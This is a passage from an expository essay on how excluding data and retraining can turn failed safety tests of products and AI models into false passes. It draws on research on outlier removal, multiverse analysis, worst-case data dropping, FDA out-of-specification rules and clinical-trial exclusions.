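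None of the filtering experiments counted that loss as a harm. Collateral loss is the ability a deletion removes beyond what the developer intended, so its size depends on the intended target. Maiwald and colleagues count all viral proteins as the target, so a worse prediction for a vaccine designer counts as a success. Rathi and Radford likewise count medicine as the target, though their separate test of biology does show damage just outside it.

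O'Brien and colleagues used school and college biology questions to check whether the filtered models had lost biology knowledge. They left out the virology questions because these overlapped too much with the knowledge the filters were meant to remove. Their general tests were also noisy. On one of the four, which asks for the last word of a passage, the filtered models' scores ranged from 47% to 54% depending on the filter. With that much variation, a finding of "unchanged" performance doesn't rule out a loss of a point or two.

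It would be more informative to test the filtered model on protective tasks, such as identifying a new variant or ranking mutations in a vaccine's target, and to report those results separately. Some of the loss would be unavoidable, because the same prediction can help both a vaccine designer and an attacker. That part of the loss is inherent in the safeguard rather than collateral damage, like the 30 units in the vaccine example.

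The safety benefit of filtering is even harder to measure. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark for this class of model translates a drop in its scores into a reduction in biological risk. A developer can now say fairly precisely how much worse a filtered model is at virology, but not how much safer people are as a result. Outsiders can't easily check the loss in virology ability either, since developers rarely disclose exactly what they filtered.

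Good's theorem does support one way of reducing the loss. If a trusted virologist consults the data without making them available to an attacker, d is close to zero and the evidence is worth having. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies which keep their weights private could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use research, but only for trusted users. Filtering alone is not a durable safeguard for open-weight models, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that controls on access to the models or the data may also be needed. All these arrangements require someone to decide who counts as trusted and someone to keep a copy of the deleted records.

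## How flexible exclusion produces false passes

Developers usually try more than one version of a deletion before settling on one. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with several versions of their biology filter, and an engineer with a braking log can choose among many definitions of a bad reading. Comparing versions is normal, but if the developer keeps whichever one passes, the pass is much weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the research on this problem comes from psychology, where many researchers had handled outliers in a similar way.

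### A test that a bad car passes one time in twenty

A false positive is a result that indicates an effect where none exists. Researchers usually start from a null hypothesis, for example that a drug does nothing. They calculate a p-value, the chance of getting data at least as striking as theirs if the null hypothesis were true. If they announce an effect only when p is below 0.05, about 5% of their tests of useless drugs will produce false positives, and this share is the false-positive rate.

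In a safety test, the null hypothesis is that the product does not meet its specification, so a false positive is a false pass. Suppose again that at most 5% of a car's wet-road stops may run over the limit, and that the car passes if none of 59 test stops does. A car whose true rate is just over 5% should fail, but it passes with a probability of about 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

Suppose the engineer can exclude one stop. If the engineer chooses it before the test, say the 17th, then 58 stops count and the chance of a false pass is 5.1%. If the engineer waits for the results and excludes a long stop because the tyres were cold, the car passes whenever it has no more than one long stop, and the chance of a false pass is 20%. With two such exclusions it is 43%. The tyres may really have been cold on the excluded stops, but nobody checked whether they were also cold on the short ones.

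### Rules that are all defensible

Most exclusions look more respectable than this, because they follow a standard rule. A common one in psychology removes any value that lies more than 2 standard deviations from the mean, and another common one uses 3. In the earlier log of ten stops, the mean was 44.0 metres and the standard deviation 9.5, so the 72-metre stop lies 2.95 standard deviations out. The first rule removes it, which lowers the mean to 40.9 metres, and the second keeps it. If the specification allows an average of 42 metres, the car passes under one rule and fails under the other. (The second rule could never remove anything from this log. No value among ten can lie more than 3 standard deviations from their mean, not even a typing error of 7,200 metres.)

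Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, looked at how about 30 articles in one journal treated reaction times. Some researchers discarded the slowest 2.5% of responses and some the slowest 10%. Others used cutoffs of 2, 2.5 or 3 standard deviations, or a fixed limit anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these choices is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them after the fact. Simmons and colleagues argue that when the right choice is unclear, people tend to find good reasons for the one that gives the result they want, even without malice.

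To show how flexible analysis can produce false results, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment in which 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After they adjusted for the age of each student's father, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger than the other group (p = 0.040). Every number they reported was true, but they had used their freedom to choose what to measure, analyse and report until an impossible effect became statistically significant.

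They also simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and counted how often a researcher with some freedom of choice would find one anyway.

| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Add 10 people per group if the first result isn't significant | 7.7% |
| Use either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Adjust for gender in different ways, or not at all | 11.7% |
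| Drop one of three experimental conditions, or keep them all | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues did not simulate excluding participants or responses, which they give as one reason their figures may be too low.

Bakker and Wicherts filled that gap in *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the Type I error* (2014), which simulates comparisons of test scores between two groups. Removing every score more than 2 standard deviations from the mean raised the false-positive rate above 20% for a short, difficult test, even when the researcher stuck to that one rule. Removing extreme values makes the calculated standard error too small, as deleting the 80 long stops did. The inflation was particularly severe when researchers could change the cut-off after seeing its effect on the result. The rate stayed at its nominal level when researchers kept all the outliers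 and used tests that tolerate them.

The variety of rules might be harmless if each suited a different kind of study. Vankov (2023), in *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers*, checked this with 35 papers from one journal on the Stroop effect, the delay in, for example, naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The papers handled outliers in 25 different ways, and none gave a reason for its choice. In seven cases, papers with the same first or last author used different methods.

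Vankov then simulated a researcher who tries several methods on data with no effect and reports whichever one gives a significant result. Choosing among three methods doubled the false-positive rate, and choosing among six tripled it. Larger experiments did not reduce these increases.

The same simulations suggest why the habit of trying several methods is hard to give up. When a real effect existed and 10% of the responses contained random noise, having a choice of four methods raised the chance of detecting the effect from 31% to 86%. A researcher who tries several methods therefore finds more true effects, but can't tell which of the findings are false.

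### How common it is

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, sent an anonymous survey to 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States, and 2,155 responded. In the group given no special incentive, 38.2% admitted that they had decided whether to exclude data after looking at the effect on the results. John and colleagues told the other group that more truthful answers, as scored by a published formula, would earn a larger donation to charity. In that group 43.4% admitted it, though the difference could be chance. From these answers and the respondents' guesses about their colleagues, John and colleagues infer that a majority of research psychologists have done it.

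Those who admitted it mostly thought it defensible, rating it 1.61 on average, where 1 meant "possibly" and 2 meant "yes". The survey can't show how many published results the practice has distorted, because respondents were asked only whether they had ever done it. In a smaller survey of 133 researchers about 25 questionable practices, most admissions were to having done something once or twice.

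If researchers exclude outliers to make weak results statistically significant, articles that report exclusions should contain weaker evidence than articles that don't. Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors*, tested this on 153 articles from six psychology journals. They predicted that articles with exclusions would have higher p-values, more reporting errors (p-values that don't match the statistics printed beside them) and smaller samples.

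| | Outliers removed (92 articles) | No exclusions reported (61 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Median p-value of significant results | 0.0020 | 0.0029 |
| Articles with at least one reporting error | 46% | 44% |
| Median sample size | 82 | 86.5 |

None of the predictions held. Bakker and Wicherts then wondered whether articles in the second group had excluded data without reporting it. A t test, the standard comparison of two averages, has a number called its degrees of freedom, which shows how many people the calculation included. They could compare this with the stated sample size in 34 of the 61 articles. In 14 of those, or 41%, at least one test didn't match.

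Some of the mismatches may come from typing errors or missing answers, but they suggest that researchers often exclude data without mentioning it. If so, the study compared papers that disclosed exclusions with a mixture of papers that had none and papers that did not disclose them. Leaving out the 14 articles did not change the results, so the simpler reading, that openly removing outliers is not a sign of weak evidence, may also be right. Either way, the survey answers and the simulations give reason to suspect exclusions chosen for their effect, not every paper that reports an exclusion. An outsider could make the same comparison for a trained model only if the developer published how many records it had collected and how many it had used.

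### Exclusion that ignores the hypothesis

An obvious remedy is to stop the hypothesis from influencing the exclusions. *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis* (André, 2021) applied this to experiments with two groups, where a researcher can look for outliers in each group separately or in all the data together. Many psychologists had treated this choice as a technicality. Both methods appear in published papers, and the usual graphs make looking in each group separately seem better.

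Looking for outliers in each group separately can produce false-positive rates as high as 43%, according to André's simulations and a reanalysis of existing data. This is because it treats the groups as different before anyone has tested whether they are. Suppose two identical cars make 50 stops each, and by chance the first car's average is a little shorter. A 60-metre stop may then count as an outlier for the first car but not for the second. Removing it only from the first car's log widens the gap between the averages. A single cut-off for all 100 stops would apply equally to both logs. André concludes that any exclusion procedure that isn't blind to the hypothesis may inflate false positives, and recommends blind procedures.

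Karch (2024) objects in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed* that André tested this advice only where the two groups were identical in every respect. Karch repeated the simulations with a real difference of 0.8 standard deviations. With bell-shaped data, a sample size of 250 and a cut-off of 2 standard deviations, blind exclusion made the difference look 18% smaller on average. The 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95% of experiments, contained it in only 56%.

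This happens because a single cut-off removes mostly low values from the lower group and mostly high values from the higher one, which pulls the averages together. With more data, the bias stays the same while the interval narrows around the wrong value. In some of Karch's simulations, the interval never contained the right value.

Blind exclusion can cause false positives, the problem André recommends it to prevent. If two groups have the same average but one is more variable, and the data have a long upper tail, applying the same cut-off to both groups removes more high values from the more variable one and makes their averages appear to differ. In one such case, Karch found a false-positive rate of 61%, compared with 5–7% when no data were removed.

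Villanova (2023) takes a third position in *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches*. Using the same cut-off for all groups can sometimes worsen selection bias, and the paper finds that excluding outliers within each group is then the better choice. On this view, choosing the right rule requires an assumption about how the data went wrong.

The results of André and Karch don't contradict each other, since they mostly concern different situations, but Karch's objection matters more for safety testing. A specification usually sets a limit on some quantity, so a biased estimate can turn a fail into a pass even if nobody intended it to. Suppose an engineer writes "delete every stop longer than 60 metres" before any car has run, and applies the rule to every car. The rule is blind to the results, but if the specification limits the share of stops over 60 metres, every car will pass.

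Blind exclusion is still outcome-based deletion, as defined earlier. Blindness stops people from choosing exclusions to suit a hypothesis, but it doesn't return the retention ratio to 1. Preregistration, a public commitment to a method before seeing the data, has the same limit. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) nevertheless single it out in *False-Positive Citations* as especially important for the integrity of their field.

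Karch advises researchers to correct or delete only the values they can identify as wrong, and to use a robust method if other bad values may remain. One such method Karch recommends also ignores the most extreme values in each group, but it accounts for this when calculating the uncertainty.

A comparison of 58 automatic exclusion procedures on four huge sets of real reaction times also found that they were likely to do more harm than good, because they misidentified outliers, added noise and bias, and generally made real effects harder to detect. One reason is that abnormally slow responses seem to make up less than 1% of such data, and many are no slower than the slowest valid ones. A rule that cuts the slowest 2.5% of responses would therefore remove more valid responses than invalid ones.

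### Ten retrainings

Machine-learning developers usually have one protection that these psychologists lacked. They normally test a new model on separate data, which deleting training records doesn't change, whereas excluding a response changes the data used in a psychologist's significance test. (Data Repair lacks this protection because its solver checks whether the model passes using the same log from which it deletes records.) But repeated rounds of deletion and testing gradually remove the protection.

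Luck can enter in several places. Training starts from random weights and takes the records in random order, so two models trained on the same data will differ. The test covers only a sample of situations, and the grading may be noisy. Suppose that deletion does nothing for the fault, so that every retrained model should fail, but each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in k attempts is

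1 − 0.95ᵏ

| Attempts | Chance of at least one false pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

A developer who reports only the last attempt will describe a test with a 5% error rate. That rate applies to a model chosen in advance, but not to one chosen because it passed.

A simple correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of attempts. With ten attempts at the braking test, each would need a false-pass rate of 0.5%, which takes 104 stops without a long one instead of 59. That is a modest increase, but the developer has to know how many attempts there were, including runs abandoned halfway and filters a colleague tried earlier.

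### Attempts that resemble one another

Retrained models' test results aren't independent. Two successive models may share 99% of their training data, and they are usually given the same test. If one fails, the next will probably fail too, so a lucky pass in ten attempts is less likely than the formula implies.

In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher who could choose between two related measures or their average had a false-positive rate of 9.5%. Three independent tests would have given a rate of 14%, but these tests were related, so the rate was about the same as for two independent tests.

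Another of their simulations looks more like the deletion cycle. A researcher starts with 10 people in each group, tests for an effect, adds one person to each group, tests again, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group. That allows up to 41 tests. The false-positive rate was 22%, about what five independent tests would produce. With 41 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be 88%, but here each test uses nearly the same data as the one before.

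So ten retrainings might count as nearly ten attempts or as little more than one, depending on how much they share. The formula doesn't give the right number. A developer could estimate it by repeating the whole procedure, including the retrainings, on a case where the model is known to be unsafe and counting how often it ends in a pass.

Dependence changes how lucky passes are spread out, but not how many to expect in total. Suppose the 5% comes entirely from the choice of test questions, which might by chance miss the models' weak spot. All ten models then pass or fail together. The chance of at least one false pass falls from 40% to 5%, but when one occurs, all ten models pass falsely. Several passes on the same questions are therefore not independent confirmations.

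### Searching with the test result

These calculations assume that each attempt is independent, as if the developer deleted records at random. In practice, developers use the result of each test to choose the next deletion, which can make a false pass far more likely than random deletion would.

In the earlier log of 1,000 wet-road stops, 100 were long and the limit was 5%. Deleting 53 records can bring the rate under the limit only if all 53 are long stops. A developer who can see which stops were long can select 53 of them, while a random draw of 53 records would contain only long stops about once in 10⁶⁰ tries.

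A separate test makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Suppose 100 groups of training records have nothing to do with a model's unsafe behaviour. Deleting any one group still moves the score on a particular test up or down by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, and the effects of deleting several groups add together. A developer who tries deleting 100 random halves of the groups and keeps the best result will gain about 12.5 points. Another developer tests the deletion of each group separately, then deletes every group whose removal raised the score. This takes about the same number of training runs and gains about 40 points. In both cases the model is no safer on any question outside the test.

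Real nudges won't add up so neatly, but the difference between the two developers shows why dividing the error rate by the number of attempts is not enough. That correction assumes each attempt on an unsafe model has the same small chance of passing, but a guided search raises that chance as it goes.

The number of attempts may not show how much searching took place. A developer can use influence scores to plan a deletion and then retrain once. Data Repair also makes one deletion, after its solver has searched the possible retention ratios. In the four-hop radio example, for any limit above four transmissions, some retention ratio satisfies it, so the false-pass rate on the first attempt is 100% for a network that breaks such a limit.

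### When trying again is legitimate

The comparison with psychology fits best when the specification is a claim about the world. If that claim is false, retraining can't make it true, so every pass is a false pass.

A specification for conduct differs from a hypothesis because it is a goal to reach. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about insulin, its developer can try ten deletions and keep the one that works. Each retraining produces a new chatbot, so the tenth may be safe even if the first nine were not, and the earlier failures don't count against it. The same is true of a requirement that a model lack some dangerous knowledge.

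The developer can still pick a chatbot that was lucky in the test over one that behaves well. Suppose 10% of the retrained chatbots are safe and always pass, and the unsafe ones pass 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 chatbots, 100 pass because they are safe and 45 pass by luck, so a chatbot that passes has a 69% chance of being safe. If only 1% are safe, the chance drops to 17%.

These percentages don't depend on how many attempts came before, provided that the attempts are independent and the developer knows what share of the chatbots are safe. Usually the developer doesn't know the share, and a long run of failures then suggests that this kind of deletion seldom works, which is a reason to doubt the eventual pass. For example, a first pass on the 20th attempt is about 2.5 times as likely if 1% of the chatbots are safe as if 10% are.

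If the developer chooses deletions by their effect on the test questions, more of the unsafe chatbots will pass, so a passing chatbot is even less likely to be safe. If the unsafe chatbots' pass rate rises from 5% to 50%, a passing chatbot would have only an 18% chance of being safe, even if 10% of all the retrained chatbots were safe.

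## Checking a pass obtained by deletion

A developer who keeps one of many retrained models because it passed needs evidence that was not used to select it. Several checks can provide such evidence, but the resources they require vary widely. None replaces tracing a record to its source, because the checks examine the model and the data, not the events that the records describe.

### Test data that the deletion never touched

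The most basic check is to test the new model on unfiltered data that played no part in choosing the deletions. It's easy to filter the test data by accident. If a cleaning script runs before the training/test split, a rule that removes awkward records from the training set also removes them from the test set.

Testing on fresh data can show that a deletion was tuned to the old test questions, as in the guided search that gained about 40 points without making the model safer. If the test data are also unfiltered, they can reveal a model that does well only because the hard cases have been removed. Once a developer has seen the result and deleted more records, the test set is part of the search and no longer fresh. It helps if someone else holds the data, or if the developer sets aside several test sets at the start.

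Such a test can still miss rare failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, one needs 299 test cases without a failure, or 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. The test also misses faults that the training and test data share. If the radio receiver records lost messages as "delivered" in both logs, a model that has learned the false entries will score well.

Unfiltered test data contain errors too, and even a perfect model would appear to fail on those records. A developer can reasonably exclude test records whose errors have an assignable cause, as long as the rule covers every record affected by the same fault, whatever its outcome. Reporting the score with and without the excluded records shows readers how much the exclusion changes the result.

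### Testing on the deleted records

If the developer has kept the deleted records, they can serve as an extra test that takes little work. Suppose a model predicts a car's stopping distance on a wet road. The specification allows at most 2% of real stops to overrun the prediction by more than five metres, and the first model fails. Engineers decide that every stop longer than 60 metres is a sensor fault. They delete these stops from the training log and the test log, then retrain the model. Before the deletion, the test log had 2,000 stops, of which 80 were longer than 60 metres. The table shows the number of overruns greater than five metres.

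| | Filtered test (1,920 stops) | Deleted from the test (80 stops) | Unfiltered test (2,000 stops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 15 (0.8%) | 45 (56%) | 60 (3.0%) |
| New model | 19 (1.0%) | 80 (100%) | 99 (5.0%) |

The new model passes the filtered test but fails on every deleted stop, and it does worse than the old model on the unfiltered test. The old model would also have passed the filtered test, so the pass came entirely from removing 80 stops from the test. Running the old model on the filtered test takes almost no work and is worth doing whenever data has been deleted from the test set.

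Failing on the deleted stops doesn't prove that the new model is wrong. If those stops were sensor faults, a good model's predictions should not match them. But the new model meets the 2% limit only if at most 19 of the 80 stops were genuine. The engineers could test this by tracing a few of the 80 to the original sensor files.

This example concerns a claim about the world, so the pass is false if the claim fails on genuine deleted records. Sometimes the pass is instead calculated from the model itself, as it was for the sensor network. The developer then has to compare the model's predictions with all the records, including the deleted ones. For the sensor network, this would immediately show how far the repaired model is from the full log.

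When the specification is a rule of conduct, the deleted records are examples of what the model shouldn't do. The developer wants the chatbot to assign a low probability to the forum posts about giving up insulin. The useful test is to ask the chatbot about the same situations and check that it gives safe advice. It's also worth showing it the posts and asking what is wrong with them, because the deletion may have removed its ability to recognise bad advice.

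When the specification requires that the model not know the deleted material, it should score badly on the deleted records. A good score suggests that the model learned the material from documents the filter missed. However, filters also catch harmless documents, like the article on a college basketball tournament that O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter removed, and a bad score on those is an unintended loss. The developer should therefore score the documents the filter was meant to remove separately from those it caught by accident.

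### Deleting the same number at random

Retraining can turn a fail into a pass by luck, or because the model has less data to learn from. To separate these effects from the effect of removing the chosen records, a developer can delete the same number of records at random and retrain. Both the targeted and the random deletion need several runs with different seeds, which set the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data.

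Rosser and Lee's experiment with risky financial advice included a control that deleted records at random. This achieved about three-quarters of the improvement that came from deleting the records with the highest influence scores, so most of the gain did not require selecting records by score.

A few runs are weak evidence. Suppose a developer makes three runs with targeted deletion and three with random deletion, and all the targeted runs pass while all the random ones fail. If the choice of records made no difference, three passes in six runs would still all be in the targeted group 1 time in 20. With five runs of each kind, the chance of such a split falls to 1 in 252, but at the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues paid, ten runs would cost $350,000. Most developers would have to use smaller models and hope that the result holds for larger ones.

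The randomly deleted documents should also resemble the targeted ones in properties such as length and source. Otherwise, if a filter removes most of one website, researchers may credit the filter for an effect that any deletion from that website would have had.

Even a well-matched control can't show whether the deleted data were errors or genuine evidence. If every long stop in the earlier wet-road log is genuine, deleting 53 of them still produces a pass, while deleting 53 stops at random doesn't. So the more efficiently a deletion removes evidence of true failures, the better it looks beside its control. The control also can't reveal that a pass came from a lucky choice of test questions if every model answers the same ones.

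### Trying other defensible rules

Most deletion rules contain a chosen number, such as a 60-metre cut-off or a classifier threshold. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, describe researchers' data-handling choices as often defensible but rarely grounded in strong theory. If several rules are equally defensible, a developer can retrain under each and publish all the results.

This is a multiverse analysis, which Steegen et al. (2016) introduced in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalysed a study of 275 women which had reported that the link between fertility and religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). The original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile, how to estimate when the next period would start, who counted as single, and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. listed between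 two and five options for each decision, taken where possible from the original researchers' earlier papers. After they discarded inconsistent combinations, 120 data sets remained, and the result was significant in seven of them.

This takes about as much work as trying six outlier rules and reporting only the best one, but readers see all six. O'Brien and colleagues' comparison of biology filters was a small multiverse analysis of this kind, and its results were reassuring because all the versions had much the same effect.

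A multiverse analysis can't reveal a flaw that all its deletion rules share. Cut-offs of 55, 60 and 65 metres all delete long stops, so all three may produce a pass for the same bad reason. The list of rules should include at least one of a different type, such as deleting every reading from a sensor that failed calibration.

People may also disagree about what belongs on the list. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe two teams that ran this kind of analysis on the same data about teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One concluded that any association was small. The other doubted some of the first team's choices and found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media. Gelman helped introduce the method, but the three researchers urge people not to take it too seriously, and particularly not to read the share of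 analyses that agree as a probability. If nine of twelve rules lead to a pass, that doesn't mean the model has a 75% chance of being safe, because the rules overlap and some are better justified than others.

### How few records can reverse a result

A result that survives every reasonable rule may still depend on a few records. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a way to find out how few. Give each of N records a weight wₙ, which is 1 if the record stays and 0 if it goes. Let φ(w) be the quantity of interest after refitting with those weights, such as a failure rate, and let φ(1) be its value with all the records. The maximum influence perturbation is the largest change that anyone could cause by dropping at most a share α of the data:

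max [φ(w) − φ(1)], over all w with at most αN zeros

Finding it by brute force is hopeless. Dropping up to four records out of 400 already gives more than a billion combinations to refit. Broderick and colleagues therefore replace φ with a straight-line approximation:

φ(w) ≈ φ(1) + Σₙ (wₙ − 1) ψₙ

Here ψₙ, the rate at which φ changes with the weight of record n, is an influence score like those used to trace failures. Dropping record n changes φ by about −ψₙ. To raise φ as far as possible, the method drops the αN records with the most negative scores. Refitting once without those records then gives the exact change in φ.

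One of their cases is a trial of microcredit with about 16,500 households in Mexico. The original estimate was that access to small loans lowered a household's business profit by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88, so the effect could easily have been zero. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, and removing 15 households changed it to a gain of $7.03 with a standard error of $2.55, which is statistically significant. Nothing suggests that those 15 households' figures were wrong.

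Collecting more data doesn't solve this problem. A standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but the effect of dropping the worst 1% doesn't, since 1% of a larger sample is more records. Trimming may not help either. In a study of cash transfers in Mexico, the original researchers had already removed the non-poor households with the highest consumption, yet dropping three more records was enough to make the effect on non-poor households statistically insignificant. The results for poor households were much more robust. In one period, reversing the sign required dropping 697 records, or 6.6%.

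The approximation can miss this kind of fragility. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, found three situations in which it fails even for a straight-line fit:

- **One distant outlier.** They generated 1,000 points with a slope of about −1 and added one point a million units out, which turned the slope to about +1. The distant point pulls the line so close to itself that its residual is almost zero, and so is its influence score. The method drops some other point and reports no reversal.
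- **Masking.** When ten outliers sit together, removing any one of them changes little because the other nine hold the line in place. Adding up the ten separate effects badly underestimates the effect of removing them all.
- **Poor conditioning.** If most of the records have nearly the same input value, they say little about the slope, and a few distant records determine it.

The approximation also missed a reversal in real measurements of two genes in 65,539 mouse cells. Removing 172 cells reversed the direction of the association between the genes, but the approximation found no reversal even when allowed 656 removals. A slower procedure removes the single most influential record, refits the model and repeats. It passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests and took just over a minute on 75,000 records with 50 inputs, but refitting after every deletion is infeasible for a large neural network.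 *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues, 2024) extended the fast approximation to Bayesian models, and it was accurate for simple ones but had mixed success with more complicated ones. So a reversal is certain once a refit confirms it, but failing to find one is only mildly reassuring, especially for a neural network.

The method also works on test data. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied it to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Dropping two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. In both votes, one of the two leading models had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Another language model judged these votes atypical, but an atypical preference can be sincere. On MT-bench, which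 uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the leader required dropping 92 of 3,355 votes. A safety verdict that rests on a narrow margin between crowd votes could be just as fragile as the Chatbot Arena ranking.

When a pass depends on a small number of deletions, the developer needs a documented reason for each one. In the wet-road log, deleting 53 long stops was only just enough for a pass, so if even one was deleted by mistake, restoring it would undo the pass. The same is true of any repair that deletes the fewest records possible, as Data Repair tries to do, because if one record could be restored without causing a failure, fewer deletions would have been enough.

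After deleting 80 long stops, the developer could put 27 back and still meet the specification. The margin that makes this pass look safer comes only from extra deletions, which also need reasons.

### Confidence intervals after outlier removal

If a developer reports a confidence interval along with the pass, the interval from the usual formula can be wrong when outliers were removed first. Chen and Bien (2017), in *Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal*, call the common practice "detect-and-forget", which means removing the outliers and then calculating as if the remaining data were all the data collected. The formula assumes that the list of kept records was fixed in advance, but the rule would have removed different records if the outcomes had been slightly different. In their simulations, ordinary 95% intervals worked well when the outlier was obvious. When it was harder to tell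 from the other points, the intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

Their correction compares the result only with data sets in which the rule would have removed exactly the same records. Suppose an estimate lies 2.5 standard errors above zero. If the true value were zero, an estimate at least that high would have a 0.62% chance. Now suppose the rule would have removed these records only if the estimate came out above 2 standard errors, which has a 2.28% chance. Among those cases, the chance of an estimate of 2.5 standard errors or more is 0.62/2.28, or about 27%, so the result is no longer surprising.

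Chen and Bien applied this correction to data on 7,820 buildings to test whether a green certificate is linked to higher rent. A standard outlier rule removed 390 of the buildings. The uncorrected p-value was 0.00000475. Two versions of the correction, which handle the unknown noise level differently, gave 0.00043 and 0.039. The link remained significant under both, but the second value is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

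Correcting for the deletion reduces statistical power, sometimes severely. In a set of record times for 35 Scottish hill races, one outlier rule removed four races. The p-value for the effect of distance on time was then less than one in a trillion without the correction and 0.12 with it. Longer races take longer, so here the correction hid a real effect.

It also covers only linear regression and outlier rules with a suitable mathematical form. Chen and Bien note that if someone looked at a plot and removed points by eye, the right comparison may be impossible to calculate. The same is probably true of a neural network retrained after several rounds of deletion. Splitting the data doesn't easily solve the problem in regression, because outliers in the untouched half can still distort the fit. Bad records distort a failure rate less. One wrong record among 2,000 test cases can shift it by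 only 0.05 percentage points, so a developer can get a usable interval from a fresh, unfiltered test, provided that few of its records are wrong.

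## Rules for discarding data that fails, and what to do instead

A fresh test can expose a false pass, but by then the developer has deleted the records. Drug makers, clinical researchers and physicists can also make their data look better by discarding a few results, and their fields have rules about when they may do so.

### Failed tests in drug manufacturing

Before a company sells a batch of tablets, its laboratory measures how much active ingredient a sample contains. Suppose the specification allows 90–110% of the amount on the label, and the laboratory measures 89%. Either the tablets are too weak or the measurement is wrong, and the company would much prefer that the measurement be wrong.

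US regulations require drug companies to investigate every test result that falls outside specification, even if they throw the batch away, because the same fault may affect other batches. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends how to do this in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022).

In the first phase, the laboratory looks for its own mistakes. A supervisor goes through the procedure with the analyst and checks the raw data, calculations and instruments. This should happen before anyone discards the tested solutions so that, for example, the analyst can run the same solution again if an instrument may have malfunctioned briefly. If the laboratory finds no mistake, a second phase begins. The company's quality unit, which approves or rejects batches, reviews the manufacturing records and can order further tests.

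A company may invalidate a result only if it has documented an event that can reasonably explain it (an assignable cause). The cause also determines how much data must be discarded. If a check with a reference solution shows that an instrument was malfunctioning, the laboratory should set aside every result from that instrument in the suspect period, including those that passed.

A passing retest doesn't justify discarding the original failure. FDA inspectors have found companies that retested until they got a pass and then disregarded the failures, which the agency calls "testing into compliance". It wants companies to set a maximum number of retests in writing beforehand. If the laboratory has found no error, it has to report the first result alongside the retests, and it can't average them into a pass. For example, a failing result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%, which is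 within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak.

Statistical outlier tests can't justify passing a failed batch either. For chemical measurements, the FDA allows them only as background information, because they don't identify the cause of an extreme value. They can't be used at all in tests of how much tablets vary, since an odd value may be an accurate measurement of a badly mixed batch. A limit on long braking distances is similar, because the extreme records are the ones it is meant to control.

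The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey had examined many of these practices in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (1993). The government argued that a batch should be rejected after one failing result unless the company could invalidate that result. The judge called this extreme, but also rejected Barr's practice. When Barr's laboratory found no explanation for a failed chemical test, two more analysts retested the sample, and the company released the batch if the average of the three results passed. The judge thought five passes out of six would not be enough to overcome an unexplained failure, although seven out of eight might be.

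Another part of the ruling is more relevant to training data. A drug maker can use its records of past batches to show that a manufacturing process works reliably, and the government complained that Barr had left failing results out of such studies. The judge held that a company may exclude only results that an investigation has traced to a mistake by an analyst or operator. A result must stay in if the only reason to doubt it is a successful retest, and the company has to explain every gap in the series of batches. Under that rule, all 100 long stops in the wet-road log would stay unless someone could trace them to a mistake, however well the car braked afterwards.

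Neither the FDA nor the judge automatically fails a batch when nobody can find the cause of a failing result. In one of the FDA's examples, the first measurement is 89.5%, seven retests of the same sample fall between 98.8% and 99.1%, and neither phase of the investigation finds anything wrong. The company must give the first result full consideration, but may still release the batch. The retests agree so closely that ordinary variation can't explain the 89.5%, so it must have some other cause that nobody found. Engineers can rarely draw this inference from a braking log, because they can't repeat the same stop.

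These rules have drawbacks. Investigations take staff time, and some false results stay on file because nobody can explain them. The Pink Sheet's *QC LAB DATA MUST BE KEPT AND INVESTIGATIONS DOCUMENTED* reports a warning from Joel Davis, a former FDA compliance official, that inflexible use of the Barr principles could lead companies to "back off" from tests they weren't required to do. A training team that has to explain every bad record might likewise stop logging near misses, so it also needs a rule about what it must record.

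### Exclusions in clinical trials

A clinical trial assigns patients to treatments at random so that the groups differ only by chance. Excluding patients afterwards can undo this. If a drug makes the frailest patients feel worse and they stop taking it, an analysis of only those who finished would compare the less frail patients on the drug with everyone in the other group.

ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics that the FDA also publishes, therefore starts from the principle that the main analysis should include every randomised patient. It names few grounds for exclusion: a patient failed a major entry requirement, never took a dose, or provided no data after randomisation. Excluding ineligible patients is certain not to cause bias only if the researchers

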